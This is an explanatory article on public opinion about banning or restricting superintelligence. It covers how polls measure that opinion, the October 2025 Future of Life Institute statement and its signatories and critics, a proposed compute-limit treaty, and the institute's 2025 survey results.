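# Public opinion on banning or restricting superintelligence, and the case for requiring public consent

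## What the public is being asked, and how polls measure the answer

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build it. Some scientists, politicians and campaigners want governments to ban or delay that work, and a widely signed statement from October 2025 makes public agreement one of the conditions for going ahead. This raises the questions of what people want done about superintelligence and whether anyone should need the public's consent before building it. Most of the evidence on the first question comes from opinion polls, many of them American, and pollsters differ a good deal in what they ask and how they ask it.

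### Superintelligence and four ways to restrict it

Proposals and polls differ on which systems a ban would cover. The preamble to the October 2025 statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes systems that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A bill that two members of the US Congress, Sanders and Casar, announced in September 2026 sets a lower bar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, asked voters about a ban on systems "more powerful than those currently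 in existence", according to its *AI Toplines* (2026). That threshold depends on the date of the survey, and someone who would ban systems that far outperform all humans might still allow next year's models.

The proposed policies differ as much as the definitions, and headlines tend to run four of them together.

A permanent ban makes it illegal to develop a kind of AI and sets no terms for lifting the prohibition. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence in this way. A conditional ban is just as strict while it lasts but states what would end it. The October 2025 statement, printed in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, calls for a conditional ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong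 public buy-in".

A pause, or moratorium, halts work for a fixed time or until rules exist, so a date or an administrative act can end it. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Ending a conditional ban requires evidence about the technology, which may never arrive, so such a ban can become permanent in practice. Mandatory standards let development continue under legally required safety and security measures.

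Even careful documents blur these distinctions. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the 2023 letter, which seeks a six-month halt, right beside the 2025 statement, which seeks a prohibition with no end date. The later Sanders–Casar bill contains both a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI, so a voter who likes the bill may support only one of the two measures. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its June survey, labels one option an "outright ban" in its charts, but the survey question described a measure in force "for the time being", until research proved stronger systems safe, which this report calls a conditional ban.

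### Samples, weights and the margin of error

Pollsters question one or two thousand people and infer from them what millions think. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, usually because the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random. Some organisations recruit a standing panel this way and survey it repeatedly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, for instance, uses a panel that the survey firm SSRS recruits for it. In one study described in its *March 2025 Judicial Study Methodology Report* (2025), 58 of the 1,363 respondents answered by telephone, an option that lets people take part if they will not or cannot answer online.

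An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take online surveys, generally for small rewards. It is cheaper and faster, and much polling on AI relies on it. Pollsters adjust the sample to match the population on traits such as age and education, but they still have to assume that volunteers answer as non-volunteers with the same traits would have. OPRE (2024), the research office of a US government agency for children and families, warns in a brief that such assumptions may be hard to justify. One reason to doubt them in polls on AI is that people who take online surveys for money may well be more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education.

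Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, ran six online surveys, three on probability panels and three on opt-in samples, and compared the answers with benchmark figures. It reported the result in *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. Some critics have since also worried that chatbots now fill in opt-in surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that the critics overstate their case and conflate distinct risks; one of the five works for Prolific, a firm that supplies online respondents, and another has advised it. A related study found little sign of chatbots. Natalia Pinzón, a researcher who was not involved in that study, praised it in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) but considered coordinated fraud by humans the larger problem.

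Whatever the sample, pollsters weight it. If young men make up too small a share of respondents, each young man counts for more than one person. The adjustments can be large. In a poll on AI from March 2024, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the lightest respondent counted as 0.051 of a person and the heaviest as 6.551. Weighting corrects known imbalances at the cost of precision, because the result leans harder on fewer people. Statisticians express that cost as the design effect, the factor by which weighting and other features of the design inflate the variance of an estimate. It enters the margin of error like this:

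margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) × √(design effect)

Here n is the number of respondents and p is the share who gave a certain answer. The first square root is the standard error for a simple random sample, which is the typical distance between the sample's figure and the population's. Multiplying by 1.96 widens the range so that it would contain the population's figure in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. Pollsters usually report the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest.

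An early 2026 survey in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had 1,330 respondents and a design effect of 1.68. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error would be 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,330), or 2.7 percentage points. Multiplying this by the square root of the design effect, about 1.30, raises the margin to 3.5 points. The weighted sample therefore carries as much information as a simple random sample of about 790 people.

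When a pollster publishes only the spread of its weights, a common approximation of the design effect is one plus the variance of the weights, for weights that average one. YouGov's weights had a standard deviation of 0.858, which implies a design effect of 1.74 and, for 1,145 respondents, a margin of 3.8 points, the same margin YouGov published. The same arithmetic can show when a published margin leaves out the design effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives ±2.2 points for a weighted sample of 2,000, which is what the formula yields with no design effect. A design effect like Annenberg's would make it about 2.8. Margins are larger for subgroups. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), gives 6.9 points for 200 people within a larger sample, even before weighting.

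The margin of sampling error covers only the chance differences between one random sample and another. AAPOR holds that it does not apply to opt-in polls. Many pollsters print one for opt-in samples anyway, and Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* explains that they are relying on a model of how other samples from the same source would have turned out. The margin also leaves out errors of representation, such as a sample that misses people who distrust surveys, and errors of measurement, such as a question that respondents misread or that steers them towards an answer.

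Even a very slight correlation between people's opinions and whether they take part can make a poll seriously wrong. *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), a blog post, restates a result by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng in which the typical error equals r × √((N − n)/n) × σ. N is the size of the population, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of opinion in the population (0.5 when people divide evenly), and r the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. For 1,000 respondents out of 260 million adults, the square root is about 510. If r were only 0.0002, the poll would miss by about five points, and the published margin of error would not reflect this. Refusals can create such a correlation in probability samples too, although those at least start from a random draw.

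### Why wording matters

Polls are most prone to measurement error on subjects that few people have thought about, and a legal ban on superintelligence is probably one. The classic evidence comes from interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse found that on a typical question only about 65% of people took the same side in successive interviews, when random answers would have produced 50%. Answers from the first interview also predicted those in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse inferred that on each issue a core of the public held firm views and the rest answered more or less at random. He came to call such answers "non-attitudes".

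*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* re-examines the same interviews and rejects his inference that only 20 to 30 per cent of Americans held true attitudes, because a person with a real attitude may still answer differently on different days. Many survey researchers take a position between these two, that people hold various, partly conflicting considerations and form an answer from whichever come to mind. On any of these views, a very lopsided result cannot be pure noise, since random answers to a two-way question would split about evenly. But when the subject is unfamiliar, the questionnaire supplies many of the considerations, so it can cause some of the imbalance.

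Polls can be skewed by acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented. Cruz, Bouyamourn and Ornstein (2026), in *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias*, measured it by showing some respondents a claim about a recent US election and others its negation. On an opt-in platform run by Cint, the company that also supplied the AI Policy Institute's respondents, measured belief in the claims was 12 points higher among those shown the claim than among those shown its negation. On a better panel, the gap was 5 points. If acquiescence affects both versions equally, a poll that presents only one overstates agreement by about half the gap, or roughly 6 points on Cint's platform. The effect may differ for policy questions, since the study used factual claims, many of them obscure. An error of 6 points could turn an even split into an apparent majority, but it would not reverse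 an 80 to 10 result.

The same experiment suggests that careless and fraudulent respondents can distort the breakdowns by group that are common in news reports. On the Cint platform, people who said they had postgraduate degrees appeared the most likely to agree with statements regardless of content. That pattern disappeared on the better panel, and Cruz and colleagues attribute it to such respondents, some of whom presumably lied about their degrees. A weaker version persisted even among Cint respondents who passed every attention check.

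What people read before a poll can also affect their answers. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) questioned Americans before and after they read a packet of articles. The 97 people whose packet warned of catastrophe became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI, the outcome closest to a superintelligence ban. The other packets differed only in style, describing AI in human terms for some readers and in mechanical terms for others, and this difference had little or no effect. Content seems to change opinions more than vocabulary does, at least within one sitting. It can also shift them the other way. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans for *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental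 Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) found that optimistic text about AI and the environment lowered support for regulation.

Earlier questions in a poll can give respondents information that affects their later answers. In the order the AI Policy Institute published, voters answered sixteen questions about AI before the first one on a ban, and several of the sixteen mentioned bioweapons, nuclear attacks or loss of control. The published results don't show how much this shifted the answers. To find out, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample the ban question first.

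The alternatives a poll offers may matter most. The AI Policy Institute twice asked its 1,007 voters about banning local data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, and worded the ban identically both times. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban, compared with 38% when the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would be subject to safety and other rules. Voters could have settled opinions and still answer this way. Anyone who ranks regulated data centres first, a ban second and unregulated ones last will choose the ban in the first pairing and reject it in the second. A large vote for a ban over no rules therefore doesn't show how many people would prefer something milder.

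### Opinion, salience and consent

People can hold an opinion on an issue without caring much about it. Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Pollsters measure it by asking respondents to rank issues or to name the most important problem facing the country. Asking whether an issue will become more important is a poor substitute. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of voters said AI would become a more important political issue, but this was a forecast that someone indifferent to AI could also make.

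How much voters care about an issue can also change faster than their opinion of it. In a discussion published by The Argument, an American magazine, the election analyst Lakshya Jain recalled that polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but had not shown how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. By analogy, broad but shallow support for restricting AI might have little effect on elections for years and then a large effect after an accident.

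Informed consent requires more than either. In medicine, a patient consents only after learning what a procedure involves and what could go wrong, and must be free to refuse, which stops the procedure. A survey respondent reads a sentence or a short paragraph, usually can't ask questions, and doesn't stop anything by answering no. The Future of Life Institute complains in its announcement that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent", while the statement itself uses the term buy-in. Polls can provide evidence of buy-in, in the sense of broad acceptance, but a poll majority of any size is not consent in the medical sense.

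### Questions to put to a poll on a ban

AAPOR publishes a template of what pollsters should disclose, including the dates, the sample sizes and whether the margin of error allows for the design effect. For a poll on banning superintelligence, a reader can get a long way with four questions:

- Who paid for it, and does the payer campaign for or against the policy in question?
- Whom did the pollster ask: all adults or likely voters, from a probability sample or an opt-in panel?
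- What had respondents read or answered before they reached the question, and how did it define the AI to be banned?
- Which of the four policies did it offer, against what alternatives, and could people say they were not sure?

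## The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 and its signatories

The demand for "strong public buy-in" comes from a 30-word statement released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Like one appeal from the spring of 2023, it calls for a halt, and like another from that spring, it is short enough for people who agree on little else to sign.

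### Two appeals in 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the earlier letter written by the institute's staff, asked for the six-month pause on systems beyond GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include every leading developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols that made advanced systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also stated that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a complaint about democracy that the institute later turned into a condition.

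Kahn (2023), writing in Fortune, counted more than 1,100 signatories when the letter came out, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies. The Decoder, a technology news site, also listed the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus. Bengio and Russell had advised the institute on the text.

Many signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause did not expect one, and some did not want one. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month halt when they signed, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. One signatory,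 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and consists of people willing to talk, but it is reason enough not to treat a signature as agreement with every clause of the letter.

According to O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025), an Associated Press report, no major AI company stopped, and Musk was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. The institute pointed to other effects in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Within a week, a campaign group had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, had urged governments to adopt a global ethical framework for AI. Governments began to discuss the most advanced systems and draft guidelines, but the University of Oxford (2024) reported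 that in May 2024 leading researchers told them these first steps fell far short of the progress many experts expected.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for any particular law or for anyone to stop work, so people building the most advanced systems could sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed, as did Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several Chinese scientists. The three executives' companies then kept developing more capable models.

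Mowshowitz, who signed the extinction statement but not the pause letter, thinks the letter weakened the statement because opponents spent years using the letter to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause.

### What the 2025 text asks for and what it leaves open

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that "it will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The ban would therefore stand if the public objected, even if scientists agreed unanimously.

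The statement sets conditions for lifting the ban but does not require that it ever be lifted. People who would accept superintelligence one day can therefore sign alongside people who never would. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, Bengio writes about what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry calls the same goal "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari considers it completely unnecessary. All three support a ban now, but they may disagree entirely about what should happen if scientists solve the safety problem.

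Russell, who signed again, denied that the proposal was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the condition of scientific consensus but omits the condition of public support. The public might reject a system that every scientist considered safe, for instance because it would put most people out of work, and the prohibition would then remain.

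The statement does not specify who would decide whether scientists agree. Many of the people who know these systems best work for the companies building them, so the result could depend on whether they are counted. Because the wording is "will be done safely", scientists would also have to predict that the actual developers will use a safe method, as well as agree that one exists.

The requirement for public buy-in is even vaguer. The statement does not say whether "the public" means the people of the country where a company builds the system, of every country with a large AI industry, or of the whole world. It also does not say what share counts as strong, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament should settle the matter. These choices could decide the outcome. The AI Policy Institute's questions on data centres showed that support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative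 offered, so whoever wrote the question on superintelligence would have considerable power over the answer.

The statement's preamble and the institute's press release differ slightly on what the ban would cover. The preamble describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release uses "most". A system that outperformed everyone on three-quarters of such tasks would count as superintelligence under the press release but probably not under the preamble.

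The institute's stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had used almost the same wording in 2023. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. A politician or researcher who privately worries about superintelligence may keep quiet for fear of being alone, and a public list of names reduces that fear. The institute did not present the text as a draft law, and a vague text can serve its aim better than a precise one, since each added detail would reduce the number of people willing to sign.

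### Who signed, and whom the headlines named

Hinton and Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, led the scientists who signed. Five Nobel laureates were among the first signatories, including Hinton and the economist Daron Acemoğlu. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, signed, as did Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. Signatories from the American right included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to Donald Trump, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim also signed, along with Paolo Benanti, a friar who advises the Pope on AI. Wozniak and Richard Branson were among the signatories from business. Others included the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, who are described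 in the press release as digital safety advocates.

The heads of the leading AI companies are not among the notable signatories that the institute listed. Max Tegmark, its president, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect any of them to sign. The institute's newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, mentions researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta among the signatories.

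O'Brien describes the inclusion of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to Trump's Make America Great Again movement at a time when the White House wanted fewer limits on AI. The gap was wide. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* contrasts the signatories with Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who had dismissed existential risk, and with David Sacks, who led the White House's work on AI and had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher, as the article discloses.)

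Tegmark gave a broader reason for the mix of signatories. He said earlier disputes had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds", and he now saw criticism of superintelligence going mainstream. He hoped to stigmatise the race among companies until the US government stepped in. The newsletter made a similar point about party politics, asking who would have predicted Bannon and Rice on the same open letter. The pairing is good evidence that opposition exists on both the left and the right, but it is little evidence of how common opposition is on either side, since the organisers sought variety.

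Most news editors put the celebrities first. In a group of twelve English-language headlines about the launch, six name Prince Harry and five name Bannon. Only Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names a scientist. Fortune's headline for O'Brien's report names Harry, Meghan, Bannon and Wozniak, while its own story, Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI* (2025), doesn't name the scientists. Gizmodo's headline names Harry and Bannon. The Independent's *Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and Will.i.am join unlikely alliance* also includes a musician, and Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* includes an engineer. Transformer's headline names Meghan but not Harry.

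The other five headlines contained no names. CBS News ran *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now* above much the same Associated Press text that Fortune had used. The French agency AFP's headline in SpaceDaily, *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), gave both groups equal weight. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) mentioned no people in the headline but illustrated the story with Harry, will.i.am and Bannon. Only The Daily Beast led with the "godfathers" of AI alone. CyberScoop, a trade publication, had the most sober headline, *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*.

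None of the twelve headlines mentioned public approval, though they are not a systematic sample. Bloomberg Law's opening paragraphs gave only the safety condition. The famous signatories brought the statement a great deal of coverage, whether or not they changed anyone's opinion, but the coverage focused on the unusual alliance and the danger. A reader who skimmed it could easily have missed that the signatories wanted the public to have a say.

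### From 700 signatures to 134,015

The number of signatories reported on launch day depended on the time of the report. AFP and CyberScoop reported more than 700, Engadget about 800 and The Daily Beast more than 2,000. By the end of the day, the institute had announced more than 15,000. Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group, reported more than 29,000 on its website, and Mowshowitz recorded 32,214. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter soon reported more than 50,000, and the institute's own newsletter gave a total of almost 65,000 for the end of October.

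Growth then slowed. An undated version of the statement's website shows 71,390 signatures, of which 5,000 came from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A page that the Future of Life Institute updated in 2026 shows 134,015, so roughly as many people signed in the months after October 2025 as in the first ten days. News reports confirm that the statement was launched on 22 October 2025, although the institute's page lists it under 22 September 2025 and the stored copy of the press release is dated 27 March 2026.

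In 2023, someone shared the institute's pause letter before its planned release, and people maliciously signed it in other people's names. The institute now confirms email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the entries. Its totals are still hard to compare over time. Struckman and Kupiec reported more than 50,000 signatures on the 2023 letter within two months, but the institute's page now lists 31,810, a drop that vetting may explain.

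Even an accurate count of signatures can't establish buy-in or the lack of it. If all 134,015 signatories were American adults, they would be about one in 1,900 of that population, and they actually come from many countries. A petition also gives opponents no way to record their disagreement. The institute seems to have recognised the problem, since it released the statement together with a national opinion poll.

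### Objections and replies

Prince Harry and will.i.am have no expertise in AI, so their signatures add nothing to Hinton's on whether anyone can control a superintelligence. But the buy-in condition concerns what people are willing to accept, and judging that takes no technical training. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained in the press release that the developers had never asked humanity "if this is OK". The buy-in condition only partly justifies including celebrities, because a duke and a rap star are not typical members of the public. The Center for AI Safety distinguished experts from other signatories more clearly in 2023, when it labelled most of its signatories either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures".

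Other critics object to the statement's vague terms. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper on superintelligence, says that a prohibition offers moral clarity but that a law probably could not easily define when a computer system comes too close to a human mind. It adds that prohibition may simply drive development underground or offshore. Mowshowitz reports that Tegmark answered complaints about vagueness by saying that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement.

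Tegmark's analogy shows that a movement can agree on a goal and leave the definitions to legislators. It is less helpful for the two conditions for ending the ban, because nobody designed child labour laws to lapse once the public accepted child labour. Someone would have to judge whether those conditions had been met. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever satisfied both, and suspected they were an excuse to stop AI more or less for ever. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level. That standard is workable for safety, but it doesn't define public buy-in.

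Ball's main complaint was that the statement had no plan for enforcement. He argued that any real version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign", because stopping superintelligence everywhere would take a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. The blogger Scott Alexander countered that people first establish that they care about a problem, and then work out specific plans. Another respondent pointed out that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power.

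Ball also worried about the word "before". He said he would have kept silent about a permanent ban, but he could not see how existing research could continue under a ban that lasts until someone proves safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised and guessed that the drafters had meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites the October statement and describes in more detail how such a prohibition could work. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. Under its proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps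 of arithmetic. The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴.

To enforce the cap, the coalition would trace the world's AI chips and let no one keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, they would have to run at full speed for roughly two years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would monitor the larger clusters. Countries that refused to join would face export controls, then sanctions and, as a last resort, other measures to disrupt their projects.

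Limits on computation would not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken 3⁵, or 243, times as much computation at the start. The coalition would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The longer version of the paper (2025) includes a draft treaty that avoids relying on a precise definition of superintelligence. Nobody knows at what point further progress would produce it, so the parties would also have to prevent activities that "materially advance toward" it. The draft cites the international protocol against blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning a technology in advance.

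So an enforcement plan is possible, but this one confirms some of Ball's fears. Two models available in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times the proposed compute limit to train, respectively, so the agreement would forbid companies to repeat what they had already done. Mowshowitz had assumed that any reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years. People who signed the statement on that assumption have not endorsed an agreement this strict. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They consider the alternative worse because, if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, ten people or fewer might control it.

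They also concede that no government has the will to adopt the plan yet. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is more hopeful. In its model of competing states, a moratorium serves a country's own interest once the cost of losing control of AI is high enough relative to the other stakes. Governments respond to the cost they perceive, and the paper cites both 2023 appeals and opinion polls as signs that this perceived cost is rising. On that account, open letters matter even when no company obeys them. The paper accepts, though, that greater concern does not necessarily change policy.

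Scher and colleagues list what might justify lifting the restrictions: researchers with a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, agreement that their methods work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a globally monitored project to build it. They quote the statement's demand for public buy-in in their introduction but propose no test for it. An executive council would govern the agreement and decide whether to end the ban. Its initial members would be the United States and China, and others would join as necessary. Until then, people in other countries would have no representative on the council.

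## The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey on superhuman AI

The campaigners behind the October statement released it with a poll of 2,000 American adults. They describe the poll in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) as, to their knowledge, the first large public survey specifically about developing "AGI" and "superintelligence". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Pollsters had already been asking Americans about such systems for years, though in less detail.

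### Polls from 2018 to 2023

In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 people about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human, for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts updated until early 2024, reports that 31% supported developing such machines and 27% opposed it. About four in ten took neither side. In April 2023, Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) defined artificial general intelligence for 2,203 adults and asked how much they had heard about it.

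In September 2023 YouGov polled 1,118 voters about stopping superintelligence for the AI Policy Institute. According to PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*, 63% agreed that regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence, 16% disagreed and 21% did not know. It is not entirely clear which policy voters supported, because the article quotes the question as being about "delaying super intelligence" but reports the answers as support for actively preventing it. A voter who wants more time for safety research could favour a delay but oppose prevention. The institute also had a stake in the answer. It said in its press release on the poll, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, that the field needed someone to "both gauge and shape public opinion".

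*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a survey of 1,099 adults, conducted between May and July 2023 for the Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies the moral standing of non-human minds. The survey used a blunter statement: "I support banning the development of artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans." Among people who gave an opinion, 63% agreed. This matches YouGov's 63% only by coincidence, because YouGov's figure rises to 80% when "don't know" answers are excluded. The explicit mention of a ban may have reduced support, or the two samples may have differed.

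The same survey contains a rare check on acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Support for government regulation that slows AI development was 71%, but 37% agreed with the reverse statement, that they opposed such regulation. Consistent answers would have put the second figure at 29%. If acquiescence inflated both figures equally, real support for slowing AI was about 67%. The same correction would lower support for the ban from 63% to about 59%, still a clear majority of those with an opinion.

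Support for a six-month pause was weaker. YouGov's polls in April 2023 found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 adults a similar question that month but tried to word it more neutrally. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, whereas one YouGov version mentioned more than 1,000, and it added the view of technology leaders who disagreed. It found 51% in favour and 25% against. The opposing view cannot explain the whole difference, because one of YouGov's versions also included one and still found 60% support. The neutral answer, which a fifth of Rethink Priorities' respondents chose, may explain some of it.

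Rethink Priorities warned that polls on a subject so new to most people might collect "pseudo-opinions". It also found that, in daily life, about 72% of people worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. When asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war.

People distinguished between AI in general and systems smarter than themselves. In a March 2023 poll listed by AI Impacts, only 24% thought a ban on new AI research was a good idea, while 48% thought it was a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. Unlike these polls, the 2025 survey let people who opposed superintelligence choose between "never" and "not until it is safe".

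### What 2,000 adults read before they answered

Bryson Gillette, an American public affairs firm, ran the survey for the institute from 29 September to 5 October 2025. It recruited respondents by text message and from a panel, and they answered online. The firm describes all respondents as "randomly selected", but a random draw from a list of telephone numbers or panel members represents the public only as well as the list does. Weighting probably raises the margin of error from the published 2.2 percentage points to nearly 3.

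Respondents read a description of each kind of AI, reproduced in the institute's full report, before answering questions about it. In the survey, expert-level AI meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish, diagnosing patients or drafting contracts. Superhuman AI, the survey's name for superintelligence, would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", such as inventing new technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI systems.

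The survey text named Meta and OpenAI as companies that intended to build Superhuman AI, which was news to many respondents. In a separate survey by the research firm Public First, 44% of Americans said they had not known that leading AI companies were trying to build superintelligence. The text included both proponents' promises of "enormous benefits" and critics' warnings of "extreme risks". It also stated that many AI researchers think Expert-level AI could lead to Superhuman AI within months or even weeks, without giving an opposing view. Even so, few respondents thought Superhuman AI would quickly follow Expert-level AI.

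Respondents then rated 25 possible benefits and harms as reasons for or against developing the two technologies. For Superhuman AI, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop it, while 66% considered human extinction a good reason not to. But 23% called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop it. Some of them may have thought the danger too remote to matter, but others probably misread the double negative and meant that extinction would be bad. If the questionnaire followed the order of the report, respondents rated all these reasons before giving an overall position.

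### The 64% and the 5%

The survey's main question was how, if at all, each kind of AI should be developed. The institute groups respondents by their answers into those who are "not bought in", those who are "bought in" and an ambiguous middle.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
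| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in: develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |
| Remainder | about 4% | about 4% |

The first two rows make up the 64% who did not support superhuman AI, and nearly half of them wanted no one ever to build it. In its press release for the October statement, however, the Future of Life Institute described all 64% as believing that superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe. People who answered "never" also oppose building it before scientists agree, so the figure is a fair count of opposition to building superintelligence now. But it is a poor guide to what would change people's minds, because the 30% of adults who answered "never" were not waiting for proof of safety.

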